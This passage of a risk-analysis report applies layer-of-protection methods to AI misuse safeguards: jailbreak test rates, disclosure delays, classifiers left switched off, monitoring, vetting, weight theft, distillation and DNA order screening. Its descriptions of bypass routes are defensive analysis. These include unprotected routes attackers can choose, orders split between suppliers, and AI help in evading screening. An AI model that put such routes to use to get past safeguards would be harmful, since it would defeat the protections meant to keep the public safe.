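The credit ranges from fourfold to more than 40,000-fold. The larger figure is useless for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, who will not stop after one prompt. It also depends on treating the attempts as independent, although the testers averaged 116 attempts an hour and many were probably small variations on earlier ones.

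The results support roughly a tenfold credit against an attacker who spends 40 hours. Anthropic would need about seven times as many hours of testing, with no failures, to support a hundredfold credit.

#### What counts as a failure

Which column of the table above applies depends on what a misuser needs. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, Anthropic expected people seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A method that works only once would not be enough for them, so Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

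Definitions of a "universal" attack differ. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the current system, reports that no attack drew answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on all eight test questions. An attack that obtained seven such answers would not be universal by this standard, but FAR.AI would count a success rate of seven in eight as universal.

Comparing with an unprotected model is useful because a jailbreak can make the model less competent. On a test of advanced science questions, some jailbreaks cut a model's score from 74% to 32%, according to Anthropic. The loss varied between methods, so an analyst can't assume that every successful attacker gets poor answers.

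Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The Frontier Model Forum has since published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale gives each jailbreak zero to three points for the capability it adds, the range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments. A common scale would help analysts compare PFDs, because two companies could then define a failure the same way.

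#### How long a known jailbreak stays open

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. The resulting delay in fixes raises the classifier's probability of failure on demand (PFD), even if the classifier is excellent the rest of the time.

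Suppose two universal jailbreaks appear each year and each stays usable for a month. If those periods don't overlap, a working jailbreak is available for about 17% of the year. The classifier's average PFD is then at least 0.17 against people who can find and use the jailbreak. If the company fixed each jailbreak within a week, this minimum would be about 0.04. An attacker who can wait for the next jailbreak will succeed more often than the average.

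#### When refusals and classifiers count as one layer

Refusals and a probe both depend on the model itself, as well as on any training data or definition of harm they share. If a customer fine-tunes the model, its internal activity may change and make the probe less accurate.

Refusals and classifiers should count as one layer unless there is data on their joint failures. That layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the complete system's, which was 0.044 per attempt in Anthropic's first test. Even with data on joint failures, the separate PFDs multiply to the same figure, so splitting the layer should never make the system look safer.

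### Classifiers that did not run

A classifier gets no credit on a route where it is switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it.

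The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that an internal setting meant only for Anthropic's staff turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 contractors had used the platforms, and no monitoring system received their conversations.

After finding the problem, Anthropic used one of its models to search the old transcripts. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had other undetected problems.

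In LOPA terms, the setting was a common cause that defeated two layers at once. More thorough testing of the classifier would not have revealed the setting's effect, because the classifier was not faulty. Like the switch on Tank 912, the classifier had stopped protecting anything without any visible fault.

An analyst can include missing coverage in the PFD. If a fraction *u* of demands arrives by an unprotected route, and the classifier has a PFD of *q* everywhere else, the overall figure is:

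u + (1 − u) × q

With *u* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.01, the PFD is about 0.06, which gives a risk reduction of about 17-fold rather than a hundredfold. If attackers can find and choose the unprotected route, *u* rises towards 1. The company should therefore send harmless test signals through every route, including internal ones, and check that the classifier blocks each signal and the log records it.

### Whether layers have raised attackers' costs

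Developers accept that individual safeguards fail and argue that several together make misuse much harder. OpenAI calls this defence in depth in *Managing frontier AI risk* and relies on model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. These do not all protect against the same user. OpenAI uses sandboxes to contain models during research, so an analyst would give them no credit against a customer who asks the released model for a weapon recipe.

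There is good evidence that attacks have become harder. Davies reports that the time AISI's experts needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports a roughly 40-fold improvement. Protection also varied by topic, with jailbreaks taking about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

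FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that did not fail, the estimate was more than $14,000, if one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

Comparing companies cannot show how much of the difference comes from layering, because the companies also differ in their models, staff and spending. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's view that the variation usually reflects how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. Anthropic's test with and without classifiers is better evidence for layering, although Anthropic built the classifiers.

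Safeguards that are harder to get past can still fail, and AISI got past those of every system it tested. In 2026 its red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Earlier AISI figures, reported in Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, show that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model was vulnerable.

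To turn a delay into a credit, an analyst needs an estimate of how long attackers persist. If a safeguard takes seven hours to defeat and one attacker in ten would keep going that long, its PFD is about 0.1. If half would, it is 0.5. Credit for a monetary cost likewise requires an estimate of how much attackers would spend. The novice in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues has up to $30,000, so a cost of $14,000 would not necessarily stop that person.

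### Account monitoring and bans

Monitoring can catch an attacker whom the classifier has only delayed, if there is enough time. Suppose staff review warnings once a day, the system flags the attacker's first attempt, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the attack starts at a random time, the chance that a review takes place before it succeeds is:

- 0.7% for an attack that takes 10 minutes;
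- 29% for an attack that takes 7 hours;
- 100% for a project that takes several weeks.

Daily review therefore earns no useful credit against the ten-minute attack and at most 1.4-fold credit against the seven-hour one. It could earn more in the biological case if Anthropic is right that the user needs dozens of answers over weeks, and if no single jailbroken conversation contains them all. In the cyber case, one working attack may be enough, so review the next day comes too late to count.

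#### Comparison with an alarm and an operator

The nearest industrial equivalent is an alarm that an operator responds to. If the alarm does not meet IEC 61511, an analyst cannot claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 for it, and many of the fuel companies used 0.19.

Account monitoring has another way to fail, because the banned person may come back. Suppose the system flags 90% of attackers in time, reviewers make the right decision in 90% of those cases, and a ban keeps out half the people who receive one:

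1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.595

This is a 1.7-fold credit. If bans kept out 90%, the PFD would be 0.27 and the credit would be 3.7-fold. To reach a PFD of 0.1, each of the three steps would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

Reviewers may also face many more false alarms than an operator does. In a month of real use, Anthropic's current classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries. On a hypothetical service with 10 million queries a day, the same rate would produce 5,000 false alarms daily. At two minutes each, checking them would take 167 hours a day. If there were 20 real attackers a year, reviewers would see about 90,000 false alarms per attacker. A company can reduce the workload by letting software close the clearest cases, but it then needs evidence about the software's decisions.

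#### Evidence about monitoring

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. The report shows that monitoring and bans operate in practice. It can't be used to estimate a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because nobody knows how many operations the company missed.

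A developer could estimate a PFD by running drills, much as a fuel depot tests its operators with emergency exercises. Testers would open ordinary accounts without telling the reviewers and behave like attackers, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests. If staff closed all 29 independent accounts before the testers had enough answers, the result would support a PFD of 0.1 for attackers who behave like the testers. The testers should also try to return after being banned, and the drill should count as a failure if they are back within ten minutes.

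### Identity checks and trusted access

An identity check can stop a banned user from returning, but it gets no separate credit for this because the monitoring calculation above already includes the effect.

A check can also be a separate barrier when the company gives a less restricted model only to people it has vetted. The check's PFD is the probability that a malicious applicant passes it. The company's rejection rate does not measure this, because most rejected applicants may be harmless.

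The company could test the check with 29 applicants who use false credentials. If the check caught all 29, that would support a PFD of 0.1 against impostors, but not against real researchers who intend harm, because their credentials are genuine. If 30% of malicious applicants were real researchers, the PFD could not be below about 0.3, so the check could be credited with at most about a threefold reduction in risk.

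An incident involving Anthropic's contractors shows why access should not depend on vetting alone. In April 2026 the company received a report that several of them had found a weakness and obtained a key to its models, as *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* recounts. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which ran without biological classifiers for about two weeks. The contractors had already passed the company's checks.

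*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends extra oversight wherever a trusted-access program relaxes the model's restrictions. It also recommends that developers report safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. A classifier's probability of failure on demand (PFD) on the public website can't be used as its PFD on a research account where the company has relaxed it.

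There is little evidence on how well the barriers a developer runs work. GovAI says that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and do not address access controls or monitoring after release. An analyst who has no tests of the vetting process should give it a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1.

### Security of the weights

Weight security may be the only barrier on the theft line, so a mistake in its PFD passes directly into the result.

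The thefts a company has blocked are poor evidence for the same reason that banned accounts are. Hired testers can try to steal a harmless file stored alongside the weights. But 29 independent full-scale attempts would be a very large programme, and each repair would change the system under test. For insiders and less capable thieves, the company could combine fewer tests with an attack tree, as Tantawy and colleagues did for a chemical plant. An analyst should give no credit for protection against a state unless the testers had comparable skills and resources.

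Someone can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained this way may learn dangerous skills without inheriting the original's safeguards. Many of the answers can be harmless, such as ordinary help with code, so a classifier that looks for harmful requests may have nothing to block.

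The reasoning that a model writes while it works is especially valuable for such training, and OpenAI keeps it hidden. In an internal test with automated attackers that adapted to the defences, the average success rate in extracting this reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a 270-fold improvement in one defence, but both the model and its safeguards had changed. The test did not measure how much capability an attacker could still copy from the answers that users see.

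A team that draws a misuse bowtie should therefore add distillation as a separate threat. The team should give no credit for securing the model's weights against this threat, but limits on accounts and investigations into coordinated use may deserve some.

### Credits for a misuse LOPA

The tenfold limit in the table below comes from the process industries and isn't necessarily right for AI. A developer with enough representative tests could argue for more credit. But the reason for the industrial limit applies strongly to AI, since companies often change their models and classifiers, and one wrong setting can disable them. GovAI also finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, so a developer has no equivalent of IEC 61511 to meet.

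Where the table gives conditions, the limit is still tenfold, and the PFD is 1 until the developer has met them.

| Barrier | Threat | Credit | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers together | Unskilled user | At most tenfold | One layer, tested as a complete system with published jailbreaks |
| Refusals alone | Unskilled user | Only under conditions | No classifier credit on the same line; tests repeated for each model version |
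| Refusals alone | Skilled jailbreaker, fine-tuning customer or thief | None | The attacker can bypass or remove them |
| Classifiers | Skilled jailbreaker | Only under conditions | Tests by adaptive experts, with a whole project as one demand |
| Classifiers | Fine-tuning customer | Only under conditions | They run on the altered model, and the tests used such a model |
| Classifiers | Trusted-access user | None where the company has relaxed them | They may allow the dangerous answer |
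| Monitoring with human review | Attack that takes minutes or hours | None | The ban usually comes too late |
| Monitoring with human review | Project that takes weeks | Only under conditions | Unannounced drills, including attempts to return |
| Identity check on ordinary accounts | Banned user who returns | None separately | Already part of the monitoring credit |
| Vetting for trusted access | Impostor | Only under conditions | Tests with false credentials |
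| Vetting for trusted access | Malicious person with genuine credentials | None | The person passes the check |
| Weight security | Insider or less capable thief | Only under conditions | Realistic theft tests and an attack tree |
| Weight security | State | None without comparable testers | Ordinary tests are not representative |
| Weight security | Misuse of the hosted model, or distillation | None | The attacker does not need the weights |

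## Credit for barriers between dangerous help and harm

Once a malicious user has received substantial help, the developer can do little more. A DNA supplier may refuse the user's order, the police may arrest the user, or a hospital may recognise an unusual illness early. The user may also fail at the laboratory work. Each of these lowers the risk to the public, but they don't all belong in the same column of a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA).

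### Barriers and circumstances

People or equipment operate a mitigation barrier, so someone can test and repair it. A conditional modifier, such as calm weather around the petrol tank, is a circumstance. Screening DNA orders is a barrier because a supplier detects a dangerous order, decides to refuse it and withholds the DNA. The difficulty of laboratory work is a circumstance because nobody operates it.

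| Item | Place in the LOPA | Who runs it | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Mitigation barrier | DNA suppliers | The chance that the user gets the material |
| Difficulty of laboratory work | Conditional modifier | Nobody | The chance that the project succeeds |
| Police investigation | Mitigation barrier | Police and intelligence services | The chance that the user finishes |
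| Public-health response | Mitigation barrier | Health services | The number of people harmed |
| Software repairs | Mitigation barrier | Software makers and their customers | The number of systems open to attack |
| Network defence and recovery | Mitigation barriers | The organisation under attack | The spread and length of the disruption |

A more capable AI model can make laboratory work easier, whereas petrol has no effect on the wind. The modifier for AI therefore depends on the hazard, and an analyst has to estimate it again for each new model.

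### The 2026 trial with novices

AI models did very well on written biology tests before anyone knew whether they could help a beginner do lab work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

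Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the step.

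Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but they make a very large benefit unlikely for those models and users.

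#### What the trial supports as a modifier

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which suggests a modifier of about 0.05, or a 20-fold credit. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so a cautious analyst would use 0.13, for a credit of about eightfold.

Even this figure describes a narrow case. Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker:

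- The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials.
- Participants could complete the tasks separately, without joining them into one project.
- The researchers simplified some of the tasks.

Other conditions of the study made the task harder. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, whereas an attacker might have a year and a friend with training. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, point out that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment.

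Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial gives some support for a modifier of about 0.13 for a lone novice with a mid-2025 model and a few months, but none for a trained biologist or a group.

### Why the figure may not hold for later models

A lack of laboratory skill was only one reason that novices failed. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND re-examined the AI group's records for one task, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and assemble them. The original coding implied that 56 people had chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

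In Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the notebooks tell a different story: only 29 participants had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate for the whole group splits into two parts:

29/77 × 12/29 = 0.38 × 0.41 = 0.16

The first part is the chance of reaching the bench with a workable approach, and the second is the chance of then doing the practical work. Wrong advice from the models lowered the first. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

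Sixty of the 77 people got as far as requesting materials. If better advice had given all 60 a workable approach, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the 77 instead of 16%. This estimate is rough because the people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work.

Users may also learn to get more out of the models. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI left much of the available help unused. They scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

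Developers are also working on the practical side. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. Most novices have no such laboratory, but if a company rents one out, the user's lack of laboratory skill no longer protects against harm. The company's checks on its customers would then be a barrier, but someone would have to carry them out.

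*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The article and the reanalysis both come from SecureBio, so they are not independent opinions.

Forecasters expect slower change. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning that the true figure was 5.2%, the respondents predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They may have overcorrected for their first forecast.

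Only a new trial could settle the matter. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described studies with more advanced models as future work. Until one is published, a developer has no direct evidence for a modifier below 1 for a 2026 model. The developer can show how its result changes with modifiers of 0.05, 0.3 and 1, but should not rely on 0.05.

#### Laboratory success and total risk

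Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. When respondents imagined a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to 0.7%, a little over double.

In a LOPA of the path for novices with AI, a fivefold rise in the modifier would raise the calculated frequency fivefold, not twofold. The forecast covers every path to an outbreak, including laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and better help for novices would leave many of those unchanged.

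### Counting difficulty twice

An analyst can easily give credit for laboratory difficulty without noticing that an earlier figure already includes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice who gets dangerous help has a 20% chance of forming a sound plan and a 5% chance of then carrying it out:

0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

Experts who estimate the novice's overall chance of success should therefore answer 1%. If the analyst takes their answer and adds a modifier of 0.05 because laboratory work is hard, the result is:

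0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is 20 times too low. Company A made the same kind of mistake with the number of workers at its fuel depot.

How to credit a barrier depends on what the estimate measured. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That study did not test laboratory work, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues included much of it.

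| Evidence for the estimate | Does it include laboratory difficulty? | Can the analyst add a modifier for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written or computer-based tasks | No | Yes |
| Practical tasks in a supplied laboratory | Mostly | Only for what the trial left out, such as obtaining equipment |
| Chance that a whole project succeeds | Yes | No |

The uplift model in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues belongs in the last row, because its success curve covers the novice's entire project.

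A ratio such as 4.16 also can't go into the modifier column by itself, because it compares two groups and the modifier has to be the probability of success for someone who has the help. If the chance of success without help is very small, a 4.16-fold improvement may still leave it small.

The definition of the top event can lead to another double count. If the team counts help as substantial only when it raises a person's real chance of success, it has already excluded answers that a novice could not use at the bench. The modifier then has to be estimated from people who received help that met this standard.

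An analyst can also count the model's mistakes twice. They might lower the risk estimate because jailbroken answers are often wrong, then lower it again by using the 5.2% from the trial as a modifier. Wrong answers were one reason so few participants finished, so the 5.2% already reflects them.

### Screening of DNA orders

A user who has designed a DNA sequence on a computer still has to turn it into a physical molecule, often by ordering it from a supplier. The supplier can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If the supplier refuses dangerous orders, screening gets credit as a barrier on every path that requires bought DNA, but not on other paths.

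Chan and colleagues review several published tests, which found weaknesses at different points:

- Researchers used AI design tools to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, and existing screening did not detect them reliably. The researchers told the screening providers, whose revised methods did much better.
- A later test of four screening systems found that some updated tools could detect the proteins of concern. The testers still expect advances in AI design to require stronger tools soon.
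- Another team divided an order among several suppliers, and obtained pieces that were individually unregulated but together corresponded to a controlled agent.

Chan and colleagues trace these weaknesses to a common cause, which is that screening checks a sequence's similarity to known hazards rather than its function. Two suppliers that use the same method may therefore miss the same order, so an analyst should not treat them as independent layers.

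#### Screening when the customer has AI help

The user reaches the supplier after receiving help from the model, and that help may include ways around screening. In one benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent tested beat the median expert on a set of tasks that included evading screening. A miss rate measured on orders from unaided customers would therefore be too low. The PFD has to be the chance that screening fails *given that the user has had the model's help*, as with the tank alarm and its gauge.

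A developer can train its classifiers to block requests for help with evading a supplier's screening. This would protect the supplier's barrier, so it is a degradation control and gets no separate credit.

#### One order or many

A refused customer may also try elsewhere. Suppose each of ten suppliers catches 95% of dangerous orders. If the suppliers miss orders independently and never tell each other about refusals, the chance that at least one of them fills the order is:

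1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If the first supplier to refuse alerts all the others, the chance is 0.05. Sharing refusals would raise the credit from 2.5-fold to 20-fold without improving the screening software. Chan and colleagues recommend such sharing, partly because it could reveal an order that a customer has split between suppliers.

Benchtop synthesizers create another gap because they make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so an outside supplier may never see the sequence. Supplier screening therefore gets no credit on this route. Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build tamper-resistant screening into the machines.

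#### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

In late 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. A *Science* report on the policy, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, describes "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes binding screening duties.

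Binding rules can increase the share of suppliers that screen, but they don't show how many dangerous orders get through. A customer may also be able to order from a country without such rules. An analyst needs results from testing the suppliers a malicious user could reach, using orders as good as an AI-assisted user could produce. Without those results, the PFD should be 1.

### Police and public-health services

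Police can stop a project before anyone is hurt, but something has to alert them first. If they rely on a report from the developer's account monitoring, their intervention depends on the same detector as a barrier on the left side of the bowtie. On the path where monitoring has missed the user, the developer sends no report, so the analysis should give no credit for police acting on one. Nor should it give credit for police acting on a DNA supplier's report on a path where the supplier has missed the order.

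A tip from a relative or a seller of laboratory equipment would be independent. But nobody can say how often such a tip would arrive in time, because plots that police never discover leave no record unless they end in an attack.

Fear of arrest may also discourage people from trying. An analyst who has already lowered the number of attempts each year to account for this deterrence, which is where it belongs, should not count it again here. Deterrence depends on whether investigators can identify the attacker. A commentary from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, argues that the United States is not yet fully ready to identify the attacker after a biological attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire.

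Health services act once people have been exposed. Whether they earn credit depends on the harm in the LOPA. Suppose an attack takes place once in 1,000 years, and early detection and treatment keep the deaths below 1,000 in 70% of cases:

| Harm in the LOPA | Frequency without the response | Frequency with the response | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any deaths | 0.001 a year | 0.001 a year | None |
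| At least 1,000 deaths | 0.001 a year | 0.0003 a year | 3.3-fold |

The table assumes that every attack would kill at least 1,000 people without a response. Exercises can show how quickly a hospital reports an unusual case, but a service that copes with 100 patients may fail with 10,000. The analyst should therefore take the PFD from exercises similar in scale to the attack in the scenario.

### Repairs, network defence and recovery after a cyberattack

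A working cyberattack needs no laboratory, so the largest conditional modifier in the biological case has no equivalent here. Misuse is also easier to observe. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real operations.

Software makers fix weaknesses by issuing patches, which customers have to install. A patch can't protect against a weakness the maker doesn't know about, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) on that path is 1. For a known weakness, the PFD depends on how soon the attack comes after the patch is released. If 60% of customers install a patch within a week and 95% within three months, the PFD for a randomly chosen customer is 0.4 after a week and 0.05 after three months. A model that helps attackers write working code sooner raises the PFD even if customers install patches as quickly as before.

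Attackers can search for unpatched targets instead of choosing at random. If 1,000 organisations use the software and 5% have not installed the patch, an attacker who can scan them all will find 50 victims. Patching therefore earns a 20-fold credit in a LOPA for an attack on one particular hospital, but no credit in a LOPA for an attack on at least one organisation.

**Network defence and recovery.** Network defence detects an intruder and isolates the affected computers. Recovery restores them from backups. Both can prevent a long shutdown, though backups do not protect against data theft.

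Suppose network defence fails in 30% of attacks and recovery in 20%. If they fail independently, both fail in 6%. But an intruder who takes over an administrator's account may be able to switch off the defence and delete the backups. If that happens in 10% of attacks, the combined PFD is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154

The credit falls from about 17-fold to 6.5-fold. Keeping backups where the administrator's account can't delete them would remove much of the shared weakness, but the victim, not the AI developer, has to make that change.

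### Whether developers may count other people's barriers

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists RAND's layers of defence against biological misuse of AI: restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. An AI developer restricts access and does part of the detection. The organisations that run the rest usually have no duty to tell the developer how well their barriers work.

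There is a good case for counting their barriers anyway. Refusing a DNA order makes harm to the public less frequent, whoever refuses it, so leaving the refusal out would overstate the risk. The developer might then block useful medical research to meet a target it has already met. The calculation would also fail to show when better order screening would reduce the risk more cheaply than another classifier.

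Hindustan Times reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. This funding may improve the barriers, but it doesn't show how well they work.

The first argument against crediting these barriers is that a barrier must be auditable, and a developer usually has no right to inspect a supplier's screening system. A supplier might weaken its screening after a software change or a budget cut, and the developer's LOPA would still show a PFD of 0.1. The operator at Buncefield made a false claim even about its own bunds, which it could have inspected at any time.

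Several developers also rely on the same barriers. Suppose the users of five companies' models reach the ordering stage 0.01 times a year per company, and each company takes a tenfold credit for screening:

| | Each company's figure | All five together |
|---|---|---|
| Screening works as claimed | 0.001 a year | 0.005 a year |
| Screening has lapsed | 0.01 a year | 0.05 a year |

With a target of 0.001 a year, all five companies would pass while the public faced five times that frequency. A regulator could deal with this by giving each company a fifth of the target, much as a fuel depot has to share one worker's risk limit among all its tanks. All five calculations would still become wrong at once if screening lapsed.

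The objections are strong enough to rule out automatic credit, but not to rule out credit altogether. A developer could reasonably claim it under these conditions:

- Independent testers have recently tried to get harmless stand-ins past the barrier, using the help that the model can give.
- The tests cover the suppliers or services on that path, including those a malicious user would prefer.
- The barrier's owner has agreed to report failures and major changes to the developer.
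- The credit expires if nobody repeats the tests.
- The developer publishes the result both with and without the credit.

The last condition would show readers when a developer meets its target only because of someone else's work. In the five-company example, each developer would have to report 0.01 a year alongside 0.001.

No one owns laboratory difficulty, so no one could sign such an agreement. The developer is the party most likely to change that difficulty, by releasing a more capable model, so it should pay for new evidence before reusing an old modifier.

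## A worked layer-of-protection sheet for AI misuse

The company from the misuse bowtie can fill in a LOPA for its hosted model. The harm is a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. The 50-death threshold comes from California and New York laws that, according to Anterola and colleagues, define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. To keep the sheets short, the company is assumed to offer no fine-tuning or trusted-access accounts, which leaves three of the bowtie's five threats. Every input in both sheets is invented.

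### The generous sheet

An analyst in a hurry expects ten attempts a year and gives credit for everything on the company's list of safeguards.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 |
| Refusal training | 0.1 |
| Classifiers | 0.1 |
| Account monitoring | 0.1 |
| Identity check | 0.1 |
| Security of the weights | 0.1 |
| Chance that help leads to harm | 0.01 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 0.1 |
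| **Attacks a year** | **10⁻⁷** |

That is one attack in ten million years. The result is so low because the analyst multiplies six tenfold credits together, one for each safeguard. No single credit looks reckless, since industrial rules allow the same for an ordinary alarm.

### The strict sheet

A stricter analyst gives each threat its own line and credits only the layers that work against that threat. Suppose the company has tested its refusals and classifiers together against published jailbreaks and has run unannounced drills of its monitoring. The analyst then assigns a PFD of 0.1 against unskilled users to the combined refusals and classifiers, and another 0.1 to monitoring. The company has not tested its classifiers against adaptive experts, so only monitoring gets credit on the line for skilled jailbreakers. It has no realistic tests of its weight security or of DNA suppliers, so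 neither gets credit.

| Threat | Attempts a year | Refusals and classifiers | Monitoring | People helped a year | Chance that help leads to harm | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled users | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Skilled jailbreakers | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Stolen weights | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 × 10⁻³ |
| **Total** | | | | **0.21** | | **2.1 × 10⁻³** |

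The total is one attack in about 480 years, a frequency 21,000 times the generous figure. The "people helped" column gives the frequency of the top event, in which a malicious user receives substantial help. This happens about once every five years on the strict sheet and once in 10,000 years on the generous one.

### Where the factor of 21,000 comes from

The analyst can turn the generous sheet into the strict one by applying one rule at a time:

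| Rule | Attacks a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Generous sheet | 10⁻⁷ | |
| Weight security earns nothing against users of the hosted service | 10⁻⁶ | 10-fold |
| The identity check is already part of the monitoring credit | 10⁻⁵ | 10-fold |
| Refusals and classifiers count as one layer | 10⁻⁴ | 10-fold |
| Untested order screening earns nothing | 10⁻³ | 10-fold |
| Skilled jailbreakers get their own line | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2-fold |
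| Stolen weights get their own line | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.05-fold |

The last two rules seem minor here only because they are applied last. If the analyst starts by adding the two missing lines, with their correct developer credits, and still accepts the credit for order screening, the total rises about 1,100-fold, from 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, with every credit on the original line unchanged.

This order is more informative for a company deciding what to fix. Even if all five of its safeguards worked independently against unskilled users, the strict total would fall only from 2.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, because the safeguards would reduce the other two threats no further.

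### Which inputs matter most

This sensitivity analysis shows the strict total when one input at a time is ten times better or ten times worse:

| Input | Ten times better | Ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that help leads to harm | 0.00021 | 0.021 |
| Monitoring | 0.0003 | 0.020 |
| Refusals and classifiers | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| Attempts by unskilled users | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| Attempts by skilled jailbreakers | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
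| Attempts to steal the weights | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |

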